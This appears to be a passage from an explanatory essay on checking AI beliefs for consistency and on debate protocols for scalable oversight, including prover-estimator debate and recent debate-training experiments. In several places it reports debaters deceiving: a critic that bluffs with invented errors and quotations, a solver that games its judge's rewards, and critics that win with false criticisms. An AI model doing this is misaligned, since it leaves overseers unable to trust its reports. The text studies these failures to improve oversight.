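The estimated rate is 23/700, or 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts.

Human verification nearly halved the rate, which would have been 6.3% if all 44 flags had been counted. CLAIRE often flagged differences that were not contradictions, such as rounded numbers or two people with the same name.

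Semnani and colleagues present 3.3% as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions. The margin of error covers only sampling error, not these misses. The true rate in the sample would be about 4.7% if CLAIRE found 70% of the contradictions, and about 6.6% if it found 50%.

Semnani and colleagues also built WikiCollide, a set of 955 labelled facts, 331 of them inconsistent. They started with 89,300 facts from important Wikipedia articles and dropped those for which a simpler system retrieved no contradictory information. On the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one 75.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This score doesn't measure CLAIRE's coverage of Wikipedia as a whole, because WikiCollide leaves out any contradiction that the simpler system missed.

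The filter probably missed many inconsistent facts. At a rate of 3.3%, 89,300 facts would include about 2,900 inconsistent ones, nearly nine times as many as the 331 in WikiCollide. Even at 1.6%, there would be over 1,400. The important articles get more attention from editors and may well be more consistent, but I doubt this explains the whole difference.

People don't find every conflict either. In a test, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose. In WikiCollide, the label "consistent" means only that annotators found no contradiction after reviewing an average of 21 passages.

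More than half of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide were numerical, and many of those were off by one. Some took several steps to find. For example, one article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second says the sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. Someone who wanted to plant realistic conflicts in an encyclopedia could copy this mixture.

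The same procedure could estimate how often a model's beliefs conflict, but the random sample would be harder to draw. A model will affirm or deny almost any statement, so there is no fixed list of beliefs to sample from, as there is for Wikipedia articles. The checker first has to define a population, such as all the statements produced by expanding 500 answers to a depth of three, and the resulting rate applies only to that population.

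### What to report

A report of a check should give enough detail for a reader to judge what a clean result is worth. For the answer "You can catch the 14:00 train", it could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Eligible beliefs | 42 statements from asking for three reasons for and three against, in separate conversations |
| Filter | The 30 statements closest in meaning to the answer |
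| Depth | Two rounds of expansion |
| Group sizes tested | All 30 statements and the answer together, then every three of six blocks of five, each time with the answer |
| Judge's error rate | Missed 3 of 40 sets known to be inconsistent and flagged 2 of 40 known to be consistent |
| Estimated coverage | Found 28 of 40 planted conflicts: 70%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 82% |
| Limits of the estimate | Planted conflicts had two or three statements, and none depended on an unstated assumption |
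| Result | No conflict found |

The judge's two error rates need separate entries because missed conflicts lower coverage, while false alarms mean that someone has to confirm each reported conflict. Coverage should also be broken down by the number of beliefs in each conflict if there are enough cases, since a figure based mostly on pairs will be too high for larger conflicts.

Readers can use these entries to estimate the chance that an answer still contains a conflict after a clean result. If about 20% of such answers contain a conflict, a clean result at 70% coverage lowers the chance to about 7%. If coverage is only 55%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 10%. A traveller might accept either risk for a local train, but not for the last connection to an airport.

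## Debate and the choice of which claims the judge sees

So far a single checker has decided which beliefs to examine. In a debate, two AI systems with opposite interests choose them. They argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the side that convinces the judge wins. Each debater has a reason to raise whatever would hurt the other's case, including things that may never come up when an AI is asked for supporting reasons, such as the 15-minute walk. But the judge sees only what the debaters bring up, so the rules have to reward them for bringing up what matters.

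### Following a single line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two debaters state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements until one of them expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind.

Suppose one debater answers that the traveller can catch the 14:00 train. The other objects that the walk between the platforms takes too long. The first replies that the ticket gives the time in the neighbouring time zone, so the traveller has longer to make the walk. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would have been confident and wrong, so the debate doesn't end just because the judge feels sure. The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the journey, and a debater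 who drops that line for another loses.

In the recursive version, one debater divides a claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the opponent picks one to contest. They repeat this with the contested subclaim until they reach one the judge can check. With ten subclaims per claim and four levels, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 end points. The judge sees 40 subclaims and checks only one of these end points.

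Checking one end point can be enough for the judge to catch a false claim. If the original claim is false and the subclaims imply it, at least one subclaim is false. An opponent who picks a false subclaim at every level leads the judge to a false end point. If the claim is true and the first debater divides it into true subclaims, every path ends in a true statement and the opponent can't win. Catching a false claim this way depends on the opponent knowing where the flaw is. If there is a single false end point and the opponent picks at random, the judge will see it in one debate out of 10,000.

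Irving and colleagues use counting primes to illustrate how debate can narrow a dispute to one claim that the judge can check. Suppose a debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater splits this into five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The opponent contests the first part, because there are only four primes up to 10. The debater then claims three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, the opponent contests the second part, and eventually the debater has to defend a claim such as "9 is prime". The judge only has to add small numbers and check that one claim. Settling a dispute over the number of primes up to a billion this way takes about 30 divisions.

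If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can only do calculations of modest length can provably decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of steps the judge has to inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels. With random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer during the game.

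### Cross-examination

People can change their story too, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found when they tested debate with human debaters and judges in 2019 (*Writeup*). Their questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free discussion, the dishonest debater could often avoid questions and steer the judge away from the weak parts of their case.

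Barnes and colleagues introduced fixed rounds for debate. In each round, each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's argument. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The rules don't specify who picks that objection, so Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick, because that is the harder test. A debater may also object that the claims don't support the conclusion, which lets it raise a consideration the other side left out.

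Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the count of two is correct, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the count of two is wrong. The debater can choose the meaning that defends whichever part is challenged, and a judge who follows only one branch of the argument won't notice.

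In cross-examination, the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate took later, so it can't adapt its answer to that branch. If it always gives the claim the same meaning, the opponent knows which part of the argument to attack, and if its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. This checks consistency between branches that the judge never sees side by side, and it works for the same reason as asking a model related questions in separate conversations. In theory, it extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which is believed to be larger.

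Cross-examination catches a debater who says different things in different places. An argument can also be consistent throughout and still contain a false step.

### When neither side can locate the flaw

Barnes and Christiano called this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). For example, a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when a quick test shows that it is not but finding its factors would take impossibly long. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and makes a subclaim for each, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one subclaim is false, but identifying it would require finding a factor. The same problem arises when a range is divided again, and the debate almost always ends in a range that contains no factor.

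The judge sees a long argument. One debater says that a flaw is too unlikely to worry about, and the other says that there is probably one somewhere. Every step of a sound argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an argument with one hidden flaw, so the judge may check many steps without finding it. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime-number example would cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But for every physics question they were studying, it seemed possible to build flawed arguments that they could not tell from sound ones.

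Sound arguments also become hard to judge when they are long, because small doubts about each step add up. Two honest arguments, each worked out less than halfway, already contained about 30 statements each. The two sides' probabilities for the end points differed by at most about four percentage points, near 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

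They conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would expose it when it is wrong. If one of 10,000 end points is false, a judge would have to check 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the argument could fail only when at least 100 end points were false, about 300 checks would give the same chance of finding one.

### Putting the whole argument in writing

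*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring a debater to write out its entire reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge, which leaves nothing to expand. The opponent reads the reasoning and points to a step, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be false, and the opponent can find it by going through them all.

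One example is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert can't read every long contract during training, but in the debate protocol, the number of steps a person has to judge stays the same however long the contract is. When people later use the model, they accept its output unless the opposing model points out a flaw, and no human has to judge anything.

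The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure its success with two probabilities. *Completeness* is the lowest probability that an honest debater defending a true claim wins, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* is the highest probability that a false claim wins against an honest opponent. Completeness must be above one half and soundness below it, so that repeating the debate can make errors as rare as needed. The honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

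In the example with 10,000 end points, one debater has to write all of them and the other has to read them, but the human judge checks very few. If the written argument goes straight from "arrives at 13:50" and "leaves at 14:00" to "can catch it", the opponent can point to that step and the judge can ask about the walk. But many things an expert knows have no complete written argument of manageable length. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols for the same kind of problem with a single prover and no opponent to help the verifier decide what to look at.

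### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to dividing claims into subclaims but no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is. The other debater, the prover, then has to find a mistake in those probabilities. The July 2026 version works as follows:

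1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be false together.
4. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. The prover earns the difference from the estimator's earlier probability if it named the right direction, and pays it if it named the wrong one.
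5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The possible reward grows by a fixed factor at each level, so catching a bad estimate late makes up for anything the prover lost earlier.

Suppose the claim is that the 14:00 train runs today. The subclaims are that the departure board lists it, that the operator's app lists it, and that the station staff confirm it. The claim counts as true if at least two of these are true, and in fact all three are. There is one level of division, and the growth factor is 1.5. The prover correctly says that the claim is true, and says "too low" whenever the estimator gives less than 100%. Its average earnings are then:

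| What the estimator does | Opening reward | Comparing claim and subclaims | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 100% to everything | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gives the claim 40% and the subclaims 100% | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Gives the claim 40% and each subclaim 60% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The opening reward is 1/1.5² = 0.44 times the estimator's probability for the claim. In the second row, the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent because the subclaims imply that the train certainly runs, so the prover earns (1 − 0.4)/1.5 = 0.40. In the third row, the estimator's probabilities are consistent, but only because they treat two of the three sources as wrong together 60% of the time. This requires doubting each source, and the prover earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 when a person checks the departure board. The estimator therefore loses least when it gives honest probabilities.

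If the claim is instead true only when all three subclaims are true, the estimator can justify its 40% by supposing that exactly one subclaim is false 60% of the time, so each subclaim gets 80%. The prover then gets only 0.20 from the human check, for a total of 0.38. That is less than the 0.44 it would get with an honest estimator, so in this case the estimator benefits from understating the probability.

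The *stability* condition rules this out. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. ρ is 1.5 for the two-out-of-three rule and 3 for the rule that needs all three. The growth factor in the rewards has to be at least ρ.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, three of its authors, found and corrected the error. The new definition limits how far off each subclaim's own probability may be, and stability must hold however the estimator combines these errors, for example when two sources fail together.

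With d levels of division, the corrected theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator.
- Soundness: for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only a limited amount of extra computation and keeps the prover's average earnings to at most its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

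In the example, a prover that is always right can earn 0.44, while one that is right about 70% of questions can earn little more than 0.31. Training for higher rewards should therefore lead to correct answers. If both conditions hold for 99.6% of questions and training reaches the intended equilibrium, the prover answers more than 95% of them correctly.

An obfuscated argument loses its advantage when the estimator gives each subclaim a probability and the prover challenges one of them. Suppose that a false claim needs ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give the claim 0% and each subclaim 90% without finding the false one. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so on average it gains nothing.

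### What the guarantee does not cover

A belief that no subclaim mentions can still affect the result through the estimator's probabilities. If one subclaim is "The traveller will be on the platform by 14:00", an estimator that accounts for the walk can give it a low probability without mentioning the walk.

Suppose the prover supports the claim that a traveller will make a connection with only two subclaims, that the incoming train arrives at 13:50 and that the connection leaves at 14:00, and the protocol accepts that these settle the matter. Both subclaims are true, so the estimator can't express its doubt by giving either one a low probability. If it gives the claim 10% and the subclaims 100%, its estimates are inconsistent and the protocol rewards the prover, even though the estimator was right to doubt the claim. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that correct answers to the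 subclaims always give the correct answer to the claim. For an everyday question, that means assuming most of the frame problem is already solved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the arguments and counterarguments of the original debate, in which the other side could have mentioned the walk between trains.

A belief that neither debater thinks of will not come up in the debate, whatever the protocol. The two debaters are often copies of the same model, so they are likely to overlook the same beliefs.

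The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a true claim depends on ten true subclaims, the estimator can still give the claim 0% and each subclaim 90%. The prover then gets only 0.1 from the human check. With a growth factor of 2 and one level of division, a correct and stable argument would get at least 0.25, so this one looks like a failure. This typically happens with long proofs, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. An argument from many pieces of evidence is safer. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, serious flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies would not overturn the majority, and ρ is 4.

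With a larger growth factor, the protocol would accept the ten-step argument, but training would need many more debates, roughly ρ^d, before it got a useful signal. For four levels of arguments in which all ten subclaims have to hold, that is 10,000 debates, the same as the number of end points. If each claim needs only a majority of its ten subclaims and all of them are true, ρ is 2 and the number is 16. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and their protocol for the rest.

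Rejecting a correct argument makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept a false one, because soundness does not depend on stability. Soundness does require an estimator that can do enough computation. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong.

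Whether debaters learn to find flaws depends largely on what training rewards. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a protocol with a proposer and a responder, both trained to keep their losses low in the worst case. In the responder's worst case, the proposer is always right and the responder loses every round whatever it does. By that standard, all the responder's strategies are equally good, including never finding a flaw. In an example from the paper, debaters trained this way make many mistakes, while debaters that minimise regret (how much worse they do than the best strategy would have done in the same situation) make few.

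### Does debate help a weaker judge?

The early experiments with language mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, so their main task was to choose which passages to show. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debates over a hidden text did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. A 2024 study found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Debaters can therefore help by selecting relevant passages from a text, which is easier than noticing a consideration that isn't written down anywhere.

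*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

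| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

For the third pair, the gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes for the last two pairs could easily be due to chance.

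Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In those pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. It took the criticism as testimony and summarised it. With only five pairs, this explanation of when debate helps is no more than plausible.

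Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a checker who can't run a full debate could get much of that benefit from one independent critique.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. Across all the experiments, people made 507 judgements.

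After a debate, accuracy among people judging alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate helped, but 57.6% is still a weak result because choosing at random between two statements would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, too small a change to rule out chance. This matters for consistency because someone who corrects one belief should also correct the beliefs that depend on it.

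The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. These judges were already right most of the time before the debate, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct than the people did, and more right answers that the debate could change to wrong ones.

### What happens when debaters train to win

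The debaters in those experiments only followed instructions, whereas the theory is about debaters trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested such training on hard mathematics problems. One Gemini model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which was not trained further, judged whether the final answers were right. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The comparison condition had no critic.

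Without a critic, the judge kept giving the solver higher rewards while the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without a critic. Keeping accuracy stable matters more than the two extra points, because without the true answers nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

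Kenton and colleagues also made the judge much weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, adding a round in which the solver answered the critic raised accuracy nearly to that of the stronger judge with one round. Elasky and colleagues found a different result for rebuttals, but they did not train their debaters, and their judges were less restricted.

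### Do debaters raise what matters or what persuades?

The critic in this experiment often pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, and the judge found this convincing. It also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording, such as whether a number had to be real, but these complaints rarely won a majority of the verdicts. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but almost never by the end, because it got no reward for agreeing.

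The balance depended on the judge. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing errors and quotations, and the judge often believed it. Even with the standard judge, a critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting replies to at most 150 words, but some subtle errors need more words than that to explain. They think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They mention similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false criticisms.

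Honesty may make arguing easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This doesn't show that true positions have an advantage, because the questions were subjective and a model may believe something false.

Carro and colleagues studied groups of AI judges that discussed a debate. In groups made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judge who was right had been more confident. In groups of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

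Kenton and colleagues also tested separately whether the critic could recognize a flaw and whether it could convince the judge of it. They trained the critic with the true answers, using solutions that did not change. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when that was its task, but it improved only slowly when its task was to bring the judge to the correct verdict. This may be because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.
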